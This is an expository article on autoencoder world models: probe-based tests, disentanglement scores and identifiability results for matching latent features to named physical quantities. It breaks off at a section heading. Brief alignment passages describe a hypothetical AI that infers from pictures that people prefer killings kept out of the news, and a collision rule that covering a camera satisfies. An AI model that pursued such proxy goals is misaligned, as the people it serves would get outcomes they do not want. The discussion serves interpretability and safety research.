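# Aligning learned latent features with interpretable input features in autoencoder world models

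## Autoencoder world models and the two kinds of feature

A world model is a learned model that predicts how observations change over time, usually given an agent's actions. A robot or a game-playing program can use one as an internal simulator to test actions before taking them. An autoencoder world model makes its predictions using a compressed representation of observations. An encoder turns an observation, such as a camera image, into a short list of numbers called the latent vector. A predictor estimates how this vector will change, and a decoder turns the result into an expected observation. The numbers in the vector are the model's latent features, which are learned during training. People describe the same scene using interpretable features, such as a car's position, speed or engine temperature, and nothing in the basic design ties the latent features to these.

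*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), by a team at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, finds no consensus on what a world model is or what it should predict, and distinguishes two purposes for one. Some people want the model for understanding, and treat prediction mainly as a training signal that pushes the latents towards the right entities and mechanisms. Others want forecasts, and accept opaque latents if the forecasts are good. The team favours understanding, arguing that a video generator can produce very realistic futures and still lose track of causes and of whatever the camera does not show.

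### One observation through the machine

Write x for the observation, a for the action and z for the latent vector, with a subscript for the time step and a hat for anything predicted. One pass through the model has three computations:

zₜ = E(xₜ)  (encode)

ẑₜ₊₁ = F(zₜ, aₜ)  (predict)

x̂ₜ₊₁ = D(ẑₜ₊₁)  (decode)

Training then compares the prediction x̂ₜ₊₁ with the next observation xₜ₊₁. *Four Principles for Physically Interpretable World Models* (Peper, Mao et al., 2025) defines a world model as this composition of encoder, latent dynamics and decoder, but leaves the action out of the formula. To predict further ahead, the model encodes once and then feeds each predicted latent back into F, without new observations.

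Working systems usually add a memory, because a single frame shows where a ball is but not how fast it is moving. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) therefore gives the generic model a fourth part, a recurrent state that accumulates past latents and actions. Many systems also predict a probability distribution over the next latent vector instead of a single vector.

Two losses do the basic work. The reconstruction loss measures how well the decoder can undo the encoder:

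L_rec = ‖D(E(xₜ)) − xₜ‖²

The observation-space prediction loss measures the error of the decoded forecast:

L_pred = ‖D(F(E(xₜ), aₜ)) − xₜ₊₁‖²

The squared double bars mean the sum of squared differences over all components of the observation, and training averages both losses over a large set of recorded steps. In end-to-end training, the optimiser adjusts the parameters of E, F and D together on one objective, so an error in the forecast can change the encoder as well as the predictor.

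A small example world has no actions and two state features, which start at s = (3, 1). The sensors report the state exactly, so x = s. At every step the first feature is multiplied by 0.9 and the second by 0.5, so the next two states are (2.7, 0.5) and (2.43, 0.25). If E and D copy their inputs, L_rec is zero whatever F does. If F also copies its input, the forecast is (3, 1), which misses by 0.3 and 0.5, so L_pred = 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.34. Training on L_pred can bring this to zero by changing F until it multiplies the first latent by 0.9 and the second by 0.5. Each latent in the trained model is then one of the named features, but only because someone chose a copying encoder by hand. Both losses compare observations with observations, so neither has a term for what z should look like.

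Some researchers would drop the decoder altogether. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* cites Yann LeCun as the best-known proponent of this view. He argues that pixel-level reconstruction wastes capacity on unimportant visual detail and that a model should predict only in latent space. The Shanghai team agrees that exact pixels are the wrong final goal, but keeps reconstruction to see what information the compression has lost. Oh treats the decoder as a design choice. It keeps the latents consistent with the sensory evidence, but a model can do without it for some planning tasks.

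### From two stages to joint training and back

*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) introduced the two-stage form of the autoencoder world model. Ha and Schmidhuber trace the underlying idea to Schmidhuber's 1990 work, in which one recurrent network models the world for another that acts. They made it work on raw pixels.

"World Models" (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) used frames from 10,000 runs of a car-racing game in which an agent acted at random. Each frame was shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 12,288 numbers. The first stage trained a variational autoencoder, whose encoder outputs a probability distribution over latents instead of a point, to compress each frame into 32 numbers. Its loss was the squared reconstruction error plus a term that keeps the latents close to a standard normal distribution. The second stage encoded all the frames with the trained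 encoder, then trained a recurrent network to predict the next latent vector from the current one, the action and the network's own memory. This network's loss compares its predictions with the encoder's latents, so it doesn't involve the decoder.

A controller with only 867 parameters then drove the car using the latents and the recurrent network's memory. It averaged 906 points over 100 tracks, where 900 counts as solving the game. With the latents alone, it averaged 632 and wobbled on sharp corners. The 32 latents describe one instant, and the controller evidently also needed information about what was coming, which only the recurrent network supplied.

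Ha and Schmidhuber note that both stages could in principle be trained end to end, but they found separate training more practical because each model took under an hour on one graphics processor, with little tuning. They also note that an autoencoder trained on its own has no information about what matters for the task. Theirs reproduced the brick pattern on the side walls of a shooting game but failed to reproduce the road tiles that the driver needed in a racing game. Squared pixel error weights a feature by how much of the image it changes, which can have little to do with its importance. They suggest training the autoencoder together with a predictor of rewards, but add that the autoencoder might then be hard to reuse for a new task.

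The Dreamer line, led by Danijar Hafner, made joint training the standard. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) writes that it "collapses vision and memory into one jointly trained object". According to Peper and colleagues, the precursor PlaNet introduced a latent state that combines a deterministic memory with a random part, Dreamer improved behaviour by sending gradients through imagined trajectories, and DreamerV2 switched to categorical latents. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) presented DreamerV3, which optimises all the world model's parameters end to end. Its decoder reconstructs the current observation from the memory and the encoded latent, while divergence terms pull the predicted and encoded latents towards each other. One configuration handled more than 150 tasks. A version of the paper appeared in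 *Nature* as *Mastering Diverse Control Tasks through World Models*.

The latest Dreamer generation trains the autoencoder and the predictor separately again. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, which first trains an encoder and decoder to rebuild video frames that have patches missing, then freezes them and trains a much larger predictor, a transformer, on the encoder's output. Dreamer 4 was the first agent to obtain diamonds in Minecraft after learning from recorded play alone, a task that takes over 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. As of 2026, the name Dreamer therefore covers both models trained jointly and models trained in separate stages.

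The choice between joint and staged training matters when a latent should represent a position. In joint training, an extra loss on the latents can update the encoder and the predictor together. In staged training, that loss has to be part of the first stage because the encoder no longer changes afterwards. A method added later can only try to read the position from the latents the first stage produced.

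### Features in the input and features in the latents

An input feature is a quantity a person can name that either is a component of the observation or determines part of what it shows. A latent feature is a coordinate of the latent vector or a direction in the latent space. How much the two differ depends a good deal on the kind of observation.

Sometimes the observation x is already a list of named quantities, such as the joint angles of a robot arm, the log of a heating system, or the pair (3, 1) above. The data then include the true value of every listed feature. Ha and Schmidhuber point out that learning to drive is easy from hand-made inputs of this sort, such as angles, positions and velocities. However, a general-purpose encoder mixes the components of x to produce z, so their names don't carry over to the components of z. DreamerV3 uses different types of network to encode such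 lists and images, but its latents are unlabelled categories in both cases.

In an image, no single number gives a named feature such as the car's position, although the position determines which pixels are dark. The encoder has to infer the position, and checking that inference requires the true value from another source, such as a simulator, a second sensor or a human annotator. A single frame may not show speed at all, or a pedestrian behind a parked van. A laser sweep is an intermediate case. Each number has a clear meaning, the distance along one beam, but which numbers give the distance to a pedestrian depends on which beams hit the pedestrian.

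Oh lists the choice between explicit state variables and learned latents among the main differences between world models. A designer who uses explicit variables doesn't need to match latents to interpretable features, but has to know the variables beforehand and be able to measure them. The matching problem arises when a designer wants the model to learn from raw sensor data and still be interpretable. Peper and colleagues attribute this problem to deep networks spreading each feature across several latents, so that no single latent need hold a whole feature.

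### Why anyone wants the match

The most immediate use is a safety monitor. Peper and colleagues describe a car that steers by neural network and switches to a simpler safety controller as soon as its world model predicts a collision. Such a monitor needs a predicted position, in metres, from the model. In the two-feature world, this is easy even when the latents are unreadable, because the decoder returns the features themselves. A monitor that must raise an alarm when the second feature falls below 0.6 can do so from the decoded forecast (2.7, 0.5). With camera images, the decoder returns a picture, so the monitor needs a second perception system to find the car in it, and that system makes errors of its own. A latent that carries the position would remove the need for the second system.

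Reachability analysis, a method of formal verification, computes every state a system could reach from a given start and checks whether any of them lies in a forbidden region. Engineers define that region in named quantities, for instance every state in which two vehicles are less than two metres apart. A reachable set in latent coordinates can be correct without giving any distance in metres, which is why Peper and colleagues hold that analysis of an ordinary world model gives no physical guarantees. They want models whose latents map to the physical state and whose latent dynamics follow the physical dynamics under that map. Mao and co-authors turn these requirements into concrete losses. The guarantee would be only as good as the map, and a map that is right on average could still be wrong for the rare state that verification is meant to rule out.

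The third reason concerns goals. Covering the camera lens satisfies a rule against collisions that refers only to camera pixels. *The Pointers Problem* (Wentworth, 2020), an essay on AI alignment, describes the general problem. It treats a person as a reasoner with a causal model of the world. Almost all the variables in that model, such as trees, cars and other people, are latent, because the person infers them from raw sense data. What the person values is a function of the actual state of these variables, since someone who wants a stranger to be happy does not merely want to believe it.

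A machine that learns values from what people observe will make systematic errors. In Wentworth's example, an AI shows someone pictures from possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. A genocide in an obscure country mostly doesn't appear in the pictures, so the ranking mostly ignores it. When mass graves do appear, probably in shots of news broadcasts, the person ranks that world low, and the AI may infer that the person prefers killings to stay out of the news.

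Wentworth's pointers problem is to determine which variables in the environment, or in another world model, correspond to the latents in a person's world model, and what "correspond" means. Some latents have no counterpart, such as the happiness of ghosts, which a person can still care about. Others, such as "tree", pick out a pattern that any good predictor would have reason to find. An AI that uses the person's model inherits its mistakes, but the AI's own model may contain nothing for the person's values to refer to.

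The argument behind the pointers problem concerns an idealised reasoner, and its hardest cases are abstractions like happiness. Positions and temperatures are much easier cases because instruments measure them and nobody doubts that they exist. The remaining problem is to find or create the latent that encodes them.

Ruthenis (2023), in *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*, draws a hopeful conclusion from the same premise. Ruthenis argues that being able to read and edit an advanced AI's world model would be enough for alignment, even if its plans and values remained opaque, because people could then define goals over the deep variables they care about. They could retrain the AI towards such a goal, or keep only the world model and train a new decision-maker on top of it. The argument depends on the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that efficient concepts are features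 of the world and that different learners will therefore converge on them. Ruthenis also expects the world model to be a single module that pools everything the AI knows, but concedes that the language models of the time did not seem to work that way. After researchers edited one to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it answered questions about the tower accordingly, but did not mention the tower when asked about Rome. Ruthenis suspects that this is partly because researchers have overlooked the unified model and partly because it forms only in more capable systems, which would need to draw on any fact when they plan.

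A commenter on the essay objected that a world model can divide the same scene in many ways at once. It may hold several rough matches for one human concept, each with a different weight, and it will leave out other ways of dividing the scene, depending on how people train it. The commenter concluded that searching a finished model for good goals is not enough, and that the search has to interact with the learning. Ruthenis accepted that a model learns only the levels of abstraction useful to it, but replied that the rest of the objection amounts to denying the natural abstraction hypothesis, which the essay assumes.

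That reply is a fair defence of the essay, but it does not answer the objection for anyone who does not share the assumption. The objection also applies to a simple autoencoder that has nothing to do with human values. If training determines which descriptions of a scene the latents preserve, someone who needs a latent for position has good reason to include a term for it in the loss.

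## What it means for a latent feature to correspond to an input feature

A designer who asks for "a latent for position" might only need the position to be calculable from the latent vector, or might need one number in the vector to be the position in metres. Five relations cover most of what researchers mean by correspondence. The two-feature world, in its starting state s = (3, 1), can illustrate all five.

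### Five relations

Write sᵢ for a named feature and zⱼ for one coordinate of the latent vector. A feature is *decodable* if some function p, however complicated, recovers it from the latents:

p(z) = sᵢ

Suppose the encoder outputs z = (s₁, s₂ + s₁²), which here is (3, 10). Subtracting the square of the first latent from the second gives 10 − 9 = 1, so the latents still determine s₂. No weighted sum of them gives it, however. A feature is *linearly decodable* only if there are fixed weights w and a constant b such that

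w·z + b = sᵢ

An encoder that outputs the sum and the difference of the features, z = (s₁ + s₂, s₁ − s₂) = (4, 2), meets this condition, since half of 4 + 2 is 3. But each of its latents mixes both features. *One coordinate per feature* forbids the mixing:

zⱼ = c·sᵢ + d, with c ≠ 0

The order of the coordinates and the constants c and d remain free. An encoder with z = (−2s₂, 10s₁) = (−2, 30) qualifies, but a person who sees the 30 has to know the factor of ten to get s₁ from it. A *calibrated* coordinate needs no conversion:

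zⱼ = sᵢ

The last relation is about the forecast. Let f be the true rule by which the state changes, and g the process that turns a state into an observation. Take a state s′ that differs from s only in feature i, and edit the latents to match, which gives z′. The feature is *used in the forecast* if the forecast changes as the world would:

D(F(z′, a)) = g(f(s′, a))

A calibrated coordinate can fail this test. Suppose the encoder outputs three latents, (s₁, s₂, s₁), the predictor computes F(z) = (0.9z₃, 0.5z₂, 0.9z₃), and the decoder returns the first two latents. Every forecast is exact and the first latent always equals s₁, but F doesn't use that latent. Changing it from 3 to 2 therefore leaves the forecast for s₁ at 2.7, although the correct forecast from s₁ = 2 is 1.8.

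Each of the first four relations implies the ones before it. Use in the forecast is a separate test, which a model can pass or fail at any of the other levels. A model with the sum-and-difference encoder can pass it even though it has no coordinate for s₁. Lowering s₁ from 3 to 2 lowers both latents by one, to (3, 1), and a correct predictor and decoder then return (1.8, 0.5). The three-latent model fails the test because it has a perfect coordinate for s₁ but doesn't use it in the forecast.

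Published definitions tend to constrain the dynamics more than the coordinates. Peper and colleagues require latent dynamics to follow the physical dynamics under a map v, so that v(F(z)) = f(v(z)). Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, write r(s) = E(g(s)) for the latents that a state s produces, and call a model faithful if F(r(s), a) = r(f(s, a)) and no two states share the same latents. *world2vec* (2026) adopts the same condition and notes that, when r is invertible, the latents are another coordinate system for the physical state. A faithful model can therefore mix every feature into every latent. *Physically Interpretable World Models via Weakly Supervised Representation Learning* (2024) lists two separate requirements, that latents correspond to physical quantities and that their evolution obey valid dynamics.

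### What a probe can establish

Researchers usually test the two decodability relations with a probe. They freeze the world model, train a small separate model to predict the feature from the latents, and score it on data it has not seen. The score is the coefficient of determination:

R² = 1 − Σ(s − ŝ)² / Σ(s − s̄)²

Here ŝ is the probe's estimate and s̄ is the feature's average value. A probe scores 1 if it is perfect, 0 if it always guesses the average, and below 0 if it does worse than that. A linear probe tests whether the feature can be decoded linearly, and a neural-network probe tests whether it can be decoded in general.

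A probe can score high even without training the encoder, because an encoder with random weights passes on much of its input. Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Can Latent World Models Know?*, measured this on recordings of a real robot arm. A probe could read the current contact force from an untrained network with an R² of 0.91. After the network was trained to predict future images, pose and force, the score was 0.88, so training had preserved the force information rather than created it. A network that received the force signal but was trained to predict only visual embeddings scored −0.16, far below the untrained baseline, so its training had lost that information. Training did improve the prediction of force 0.4 seconds ahead, raising R² from 0.38 to 0.47.

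A powerful probe can also compute the feature itself instead of reading it from the latents. If the encoder just copied the camera image, a large enough probe would still find the car, though the latents would be no more interpretable than pixels. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a check that Hewitt and Liang introduced in 2019. They train a second probe on randomly assigned labels and subtract its accuracy from that of the real probe. The difference, called selectivity, is small when the probe can fit random labels almost as well as real ones.

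*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), a study of language models, shows why probe scores should be compared with those of control probes. On a task with about eight colours as possible answers, neural-network probes for six models ranked the right answer in their top ten at least 82 per cent of the time. Control probes did as well or better for all six models, so the scores were not evidence that the models' internal vectors encoded the colour.

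The main limitation of probes, which no control task removes, is that a strong enough probe will find features the model never uses. In the three-latent world, a probe on the first coordinate scores a perfect 1. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider deliberately produced the same failure in CartPole, a simulated task with a pole hinged to a moving cart. They kept the encoding perfect and added noise to the predicted transitions. Both linear and neural-network probes stayed at an R² of 1 while the planner's reward fell. When they scrambled the state with an invertible nonlinear function, the neural-network probe still scored 1, but the linear probe did badly even without noise, so a linear probe can miss a feature that is fully present.

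### Scores for single coordinates

Neither kind of probe shows whether a feature has its own coordinate. The usual measure of this is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). *ICE-BeeM* (2020), a paper on recovering hidden sources from observed data, describes computing the correlation between every latent and every true feature, finding the one-to-one pairing with the highest average, and reporting that average. If s₁ and s₂ are independent and have equal variance, each latent of the sum-and-difference encoder has a correlation of magnitude 0.71 with each feature, so the encoder's MCC is 0.71 even though a linear probe scores 1.

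Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, tested such scores on encoders they had constructed by hand, so that they knew what each score ought to be. MCC failed in several ways:

- It rises towards 1 for an encoder that mixes features if the features are themselves strongly correlated. With z = (s₁ + ½s₂, ½s₁ + s₂), for instance, MCC is 0.89 for independent features and 0.99 for features with a correlation of 0.9, though the encoder is the same.
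- It ignores missing features, because it scores only matched pairs. An encoder that kept one feature out of ten still scored 1.0.
- It rewards chance matches when latents are numerous and samples few. With half as many latents as samples, pure noise scored 0.83.

The disentanglement score, DCI-D, uses a probe trained to predict every feature from the latents. It measures how important each latent is for each prediction, and equals 1 if every latent matters for at most one feature. Unlike MCC, it can handle features that occupy several coordinates. But Joshi and colleagues found that it drops almost to zero for mixed encodings when the features are correlated, even if the encoder has lost no information. It can also be misleadingly high. For one encoder that mixed the features, the score rose from about 0.42 to 0.80 as the number of latents grew from 1.5 to 10 times the number of features,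 although the features stayed mixed throughout. Joshi and colleagues recommend reporting the score of a random encoder beside any of these measures.

Correlation also does not measure whether the units match. A latent equal to 10s₁ correlates perfectly with s₁ but is wrong by 27 when s₁ is 3. Calibration needs its own measure, such as the average of |zⱼ − sᵢ| in metres or degrees. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider report an error of this kind for their probes, both in physical units and as a percentage of the error of a probe trained on shuffled targets. Across three world models and three simple control tasks, the percentage error was 0 to 7 per cent for positions in most conditions, and 3 to 22 per cent for velocities. Calibration error also does not show whether anything depends on the coordinate, since the first latent in the three-latent world is unused but has an error of zero.

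Only an intervention directly tests how the predictor uses a latent. Someone changes the latent, runs the predictor and compares the new forecast with what would have happened in a changed world. A simulator can supply that outcome, but a recording usually can't. The edit itself may also make the result misleading. Setting the third latent to 2 while the first stays at 3 creates a vector that the encoder never outputs, and a more complicated predictor might respond to it in ways that reveal little about ordinary forecasts.

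### Readable features and used features

Tan and colleagues designed their main experiments to compare readability with use. They built PokeWorld, a simulated arena in which a robot finger pushes an object. The object's mass, drag and contact stiffness vary between episodes without changing its appearance. Drag determines how quickly a gliding object slows down, and mass determines how much a push changes its velocity. Stiffness determines the height and duration of the force peak on contact but hardly affects the motion.

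They first measured how well mass, drag and stiffness could be recovered from the sensor data. A recurrent network trained directly on 16-step stretches of images, finger motion and touch recovered mass with an R² of 0.71, drag with 0.41 and stiffness with 0.78 when the stretch included contact. When the object only glided, the network recovered drag with an R² of 0.99. A low score from a world model's latents would therefore not necessarily mean that the sensor data lacked the information.

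The world models had about five million parameters and trained on 4,000 episodes. They were not autoencoders. They predicted the encoder's own output for future frames, and some of them also predicted future touch and finger motion. The first test was a linear probe on the predictor's internal state:

| Model receives | Model predicts | Mass R² | Drag R² | Stiffness R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| images | latents | 0.13 | 0.07 | −0.03 |
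| images, finger motion, touch | latents | 0.21 | 0.14 | −0.01 |
| images | latents, touch | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.43 |
| images, finger motion, touch | latents, finger motion, touch | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.50 |

Stiffness became readable when the model had to predict touch, but receiving touch as input did not help. Tan and colleagues explain this through the squared-error loss. The best prediction under that loss is the average future, so encoding a parameter lowers the loss only if the parameter shifts that average. Stiffness barely shifts future images but strongly shifts the touch peak. The same reasoning fits velocity, which barely changes the next frame but greatly changes the sixteenth. Adding predictions 4 and 16 steps ahead raised the velocity score from 0.30 to 0.64 in one setting.

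Neural-network probes recovered no more than linear ones. For mass in the images-only model, they scored 0.00 against the linear probe's 0.13, which shows that a trained probe can perform much worse than the best possible function. The pattern also held when a pixel decoder replaced latent prediction. Probes for stiffness scored 0.57 in a model that also predicted touch and −0.01 in one that did not, while those for drag scored below 0.1 in both. Each of these two checks was a single training run, but they suggest the finding applies to autoencoders as well.

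The second test asked whether forecasts depend on a parameter as they should. Tan and colleagues computed how steeply a forecast, such as the distance an object will travel, changes with the parameter across many episodes, and divided by the slope for the true outcome:

S = (slope of forecast) / (slope of true outcome)

S is 1 for a forecast that follows the physics and 0 for one that does not depend on the parameter. For the model that received and predicted every sensor stream, S was 1.04, and its forecast glides were shorter when drag was higher. A linear probe on those glides estimated drag more accurately than it had during contact, but much less accurately than the recurrent network could from the sensors. The forecasts therefore responded correctly to drag even though the linear readout was weak.

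Tan and colleagues also found the opposite in another model, which they trained with extra targets meant to make the parameters linearly readable. For drag, the target was the change in the logarithm of the object's speed over four steps, which is proportional to drag. A linear probe then read drag from glides almost perfectly, but the model's forecast glides became longer as drag increased, when they should have become shorter.

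A broader comparison used three models that also received the object's position and velocity. The readout is the linear probe's R² at the start of each test. S concerns the predicted effect of a push for mass and stiffness, and the predicted glide after release for drag.

| Parameter | Measure | Baseline | With extra targets | Given true parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | readout | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
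| Mass | S | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.56 |
| Stiffness | readout | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| Stiffness | S | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| Drag | readout | 0.06 | 0.41 | 0.70 |
| Drag | S | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.55 |

The extra targets improved every readout more than they improved use. Stiffness did best on both measures, probably because peak force, which depends directly on stiffness, was already a prediction target. In another variant, the latents had to predict the three parameters themselves, which is close to a feature-consistency loss. In that variant, drag was readable at 0.25 at the moment of release, but S was still 0.00.

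Part of the problem was in the last stage of the predictor. Tan and colleagues froze the model with extra targets and trained new output layers on the same pushes. Layers trained to match future latents predicted the effect of a push with a relative error of 0.34, and supplying the true parameters only reduced this to 0.33. Layers trained directly on the effect of the push reached 0.19 without the parameters. The frozen latents already contained most of the information needed for the forecast, but the training objective had done little to train the output layers to use it.

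These are small models in a two-dimensional world with three hidden parameters, and larger models may behave differently. The slope test varies the parameter in the simulator, not the latent, so it can show that forecasts follow drag but not which latents carry the drag information. Still, the forecast that responded to drag in the wrong direction shows that a model doesn't always use a readable parameter correctly.

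### Cases that strain the definitions

Joshi and colleagues describe a voltage V encoded in two latents as V = √(a₁² + a₂²). Neither latent predicts V by itself, but a neural-network probe recovers it from the pair. If a designer wants to keep the voltage separate from other features, the sensible unit is a block of coordinates that encodes only the voltage. *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure* (2026) uses MCC to evaluate single coordinates and R² after alignment to evaluate groups of them.

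An angular feature requires a choice of representation. Angles of 359° and 1° are two degrees apart, but a coordinate calibrated in degrees jumps by 358 between them. No continuous encoder can remove this jump, because a circle does not fit onto a line without a break or an overlap. The pair (cos θ, sin θ) has no jump, so a feature loss should use those two numbers as its targets. A linear probe can recover the pair but not θ from the same latents, so whether a feature counts as linearly decodable depends on how it is represented.

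Large video models appear to use a similar but much more redundant solution. In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) showed two pretrained video encoders clips of a moving ball. Probes read the ball's direction of motion with an R² of 0.97 from internal units whose preferred directions covered the whole circle. When the researchers tried to change the direction by shifting the internal state along one probe axis, they missed the target by more than 80° on average. Shifting it along all the dozens of probe axes they had found brought the error below 0.5°. They measured the result with a probe rather than from a forecast, so this is evidence about how the encoder stores direction, not about whether any prediction depends on it.

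Features that always move together cause a different problem. In another example from Joshi and colleagues, a resistor's resistance R rises linearly with its temperature T, and the voltage is V = IR, where I is the current. A latent proportional to R is then also a scaled and shifted copy of T, so it satisfies *one coordinate per feature* for both. Calibration fixes the latent's units but not which quantity it stands for. Testing use would require knowing what happens when R changes and T doesn't, as when an engineer swaps in another resistor, and the data contain no such case. The circuit has four named features but only two degrees of freedom, so an encoder that keeps only temperature and current loses no information. When the omitted feature depended on two others, none of the scores in their study reflected this. If a thermostat merely makes temperature and current tend to rise together,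 the cases where they don't can in principle be used to tell them apart.

Even the weakest relation can fail when the image contains two identical balls. Swapping the balls leaves the image unchanged, so a single frame doesn't determine which one is "ball 1". If their positions along a line are independent and identically distributed, the best guess for ball 1 is the midpoint between the two, and the probe's R² cannot exceed 0.5, even though the latents may encode both positions exactly. The problem is the feature's name. It can be fixed by comparing the two positions as an unordered pair or by choosing a name that the image supports, such as "the left-hand ball". That name makes forecasting harder, because it passes from one ball to the other when they cross.

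### When a readout is enough

*Physical AI* (2026), a monograph by the Physical Intelligence Team at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, holds that physically meaningful readouts matter more than a physical name for every coordinate. It argues that changing the latent coordinates doesn't affect a model's predictions, provided that every part reading or writing the latents changes to match. The sum-and-difference model forecasts exactly as well as the copying model, so insisting on the copying model would only be a preference about how the same information is recorded.

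The monograph's own standard is that the latents should be sufficient to answer a stated set of questions. For every question in the set and every permitted sequence of actions, the answer's probability given the latents should approximately equal its probability given the full history. The designer must specify the questions, the time horizon and the tolerance. For a robot opening a drawer, the latents can omit the wood grain but must encode whether the drawer is latched. A rough temperature range is enough to decide whether an object is safe to touch, but not to measure its temperature precisely.

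This is a strong position, and it seems right for a safety monitor, which can use a distance equally well whether it comes from one latent or from a weighted sum of thirty. It does matter that engineers test the readout on predicted latents against later outcomes, since the PokeWorld model could read the current drag almost perfectly and still forecast the glide wrongly. Reachability analysis can also work with a linear readout. "Less than two metres apart" becomes w·z + b < 2, a region with a flat boundary in latent space. A neural-network readout makes the boundary curved, and engineers then have to verify that network too. Training either kind of readout still requires labels that give the feature's true values.

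Editing a model is harder than reading from it. To find out what would happen with twice the drag, an engineer has to write a value into the latents, and a readout only extracts values. Infinitely many latent vectors can give the same reading, and the readout does not show which of them would make the predictor forecast a world with more drag. A dedicated coordinate, or a known block of coordinates, is useful for such edits as long as the forecast responds to it.

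## Why equally accurate models can have different latent features

A prediction loss does not reward a model for having a dedicated coordinate for each named feature. For any model with such coordinates, infinitely many others make exactly the same predictions without them. The sum-and-difference model is one example, and the rest follow from a short argument.

### The reparameterisation argument

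Take a trained model with encoder E, predictor F and decoder D, and any invertible map M that turns latent vectors into other latent vectors. Build a second model from these parts:

E′(x) = M(E(x))

F′(z, a) = M(F(M⁻¹(z), a))

D′(z) = D(M⁻¹(z))

The new encoder applies M to the old latents. The new predictor undoes M, predicts as before and applies M again, and the new decoder undoes M before decoding. In the full forecast, each M meets an M⁻¹ and the two cancel:

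D′(F′(E′(x), a)) = D(F(E(x), a))

The two models therefore have the same loss, provided that three premises hold:

1. M is invertible, so that it merges no two latent vectors.
2. The loss depends on the latents only through the decoder's output. This is true of L_rec and L_pred, but a penalty on the latents themselves can differ between the two models.
3. The networks can represent the new parts. A linear M usually costs nothing here, because a designer can multiply it into the weights of the layers just before and after the latents.

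Under these premises the models make the same forecast for every observation and action, so neither more training data nor a test on new data can distinguish them. Their longer forecasts also match, because the M⁻¹ at the start of each step cancels the M at the end of the previous one.

In the two-feature world, the matrix M = [[1, 1], [1, −1]] turns the copying model into the sum-and-difference model. Its inverse takes half the sum and half the difference of the two latent features.

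| | Copying model | Model with M |
|---|---|---|
| Latents now | (3, 1) | (4, 2) |
| Predictor matrix | [[0.9, 0], [0, 0.5]] | [[0.7, 0.2], [0.2, 0.7]] |
| Next latents | (2.7, 0.5) | (3.2, 2.2) |
| Decoded forecast | (2.7, 0.5) | (2.7, 0.5) |
| Latents after two steps | (2.43, 0.25) | (2.68, 2.18) |
| Decoded forecast | (2.43, 0.25) | (2.43, 0.25) |

In the right-hand column, the next latents are 0.7 × 4 + 0.2 × 2 = 3.2 and 0.2 × 4 + 0.7 × 2 = 2.2. Half their sum is 2.7 and half their difference is 0.5, the same values as in the copying model's forecast.

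The difference matters when someone uses the latents directly. A monitor that treats the first latent as the first feature reads 4 when the true value is 3. An alarm meant to go off when the second feature falls below 0.6 should go off after one step, but the second latent is 2.2 at that point and doesn't fall below 0.6 until step 16.

Editing the latents also goes wrong. Suppose an engineer sets the first latent to 3, intending to keep the first feature at its current value. The latents become (3, 2), which decode to (2.5, 0.5) instead of (3, 1), so an edit that should have changed nothing alters both features.

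M can also be nonlinear. *SplitJEPA* (Hua, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with one feature that should stay constant between two views of a scene and another that may vary. M adds the square of the varying feature to the constant one. The states (2, 1) and (2, 2) then become (3, 1) and (6, 2), so the first latent doubles although the feature it should encode has not changed. A decoder that subtracts the square recovers the original values and reproduces every observation.

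In the two-feature world, this map gives the latents (s₁ + s₂², s₂), and the predictor has to compute (0.9z₁ − 0.65z₂², 0.5z₂). Allowing only linear predictors would rule out this model, because the third premise would no longer hold. The sum-and-difference model would remain, because its predictor is linear.

### Independent latents are not enough

A designer might try to remove the ambiguity by constraining the latents, most obviously to be statistically independent. Statisticians have studied this idea for decades as independent component analysis (ICA), a method for recovering separate sources from mixed recordings, such as individual voices from several microphones.

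Whether independence is enough to identify the sources depends on the kind of mixing. If the sources are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, their sum and difference are also independent and normally distributed, so even linear mixing leaves the sources undetermined. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, describe this as an old problem in factor analysis, where the data don't determine the rotation of the factors, and note that non-normal sources solve it in the linear case. For example, two independent features with uniform distributions fill a square. Rotating the square by 45 degrees makes it a diamond, and the new coordinates are dependent because one must be near its midpoint when the other is at an extreme. Requiring independence therefore identifies the original axes, apart from their order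 and scale.

Nonlinear mixing removes this advantage. In *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis* (1998; journal version 1999), Hyvärinen and Pajunen proved that there are infinitely many solutions if the mixing function is unrestricted. Their construction takes any two observed variables, x₁ and x₂, keeps x₁, and replaces x₂ with its rank among all cases that have the same x₁, expressed as a fraction between 0 and 1. That fraction has the same uniform distribution whatever x₁ is, so it is independent of x₁, and the two together still determine x₂. x₁ therefore passes the independence test for a source, even if it is a mixture of several features.

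*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proved a related result about latents whose whole distribution is fixed in advance. For two or more independent features with any density, infinitely many invertible maps make every new latent depend on every feature but leave the joint distribution unchanged. One way to construct such a map is to convert each feature to a normal distribution, rotate the result, and convert each coordinate back. A penalty that compares the latents' distribution with a target distribution therefore gives the original features and the mixed latents the same score.

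Neither result rules out success on a particular data set. Locatello and colleagues conclude that success needs inductive biases, meaning preferences built into the model that suit the data. Time order and actions can supply further information that, under suitable assumptions, removes much of the ambiguity.

### What happened in 12,000 trained models

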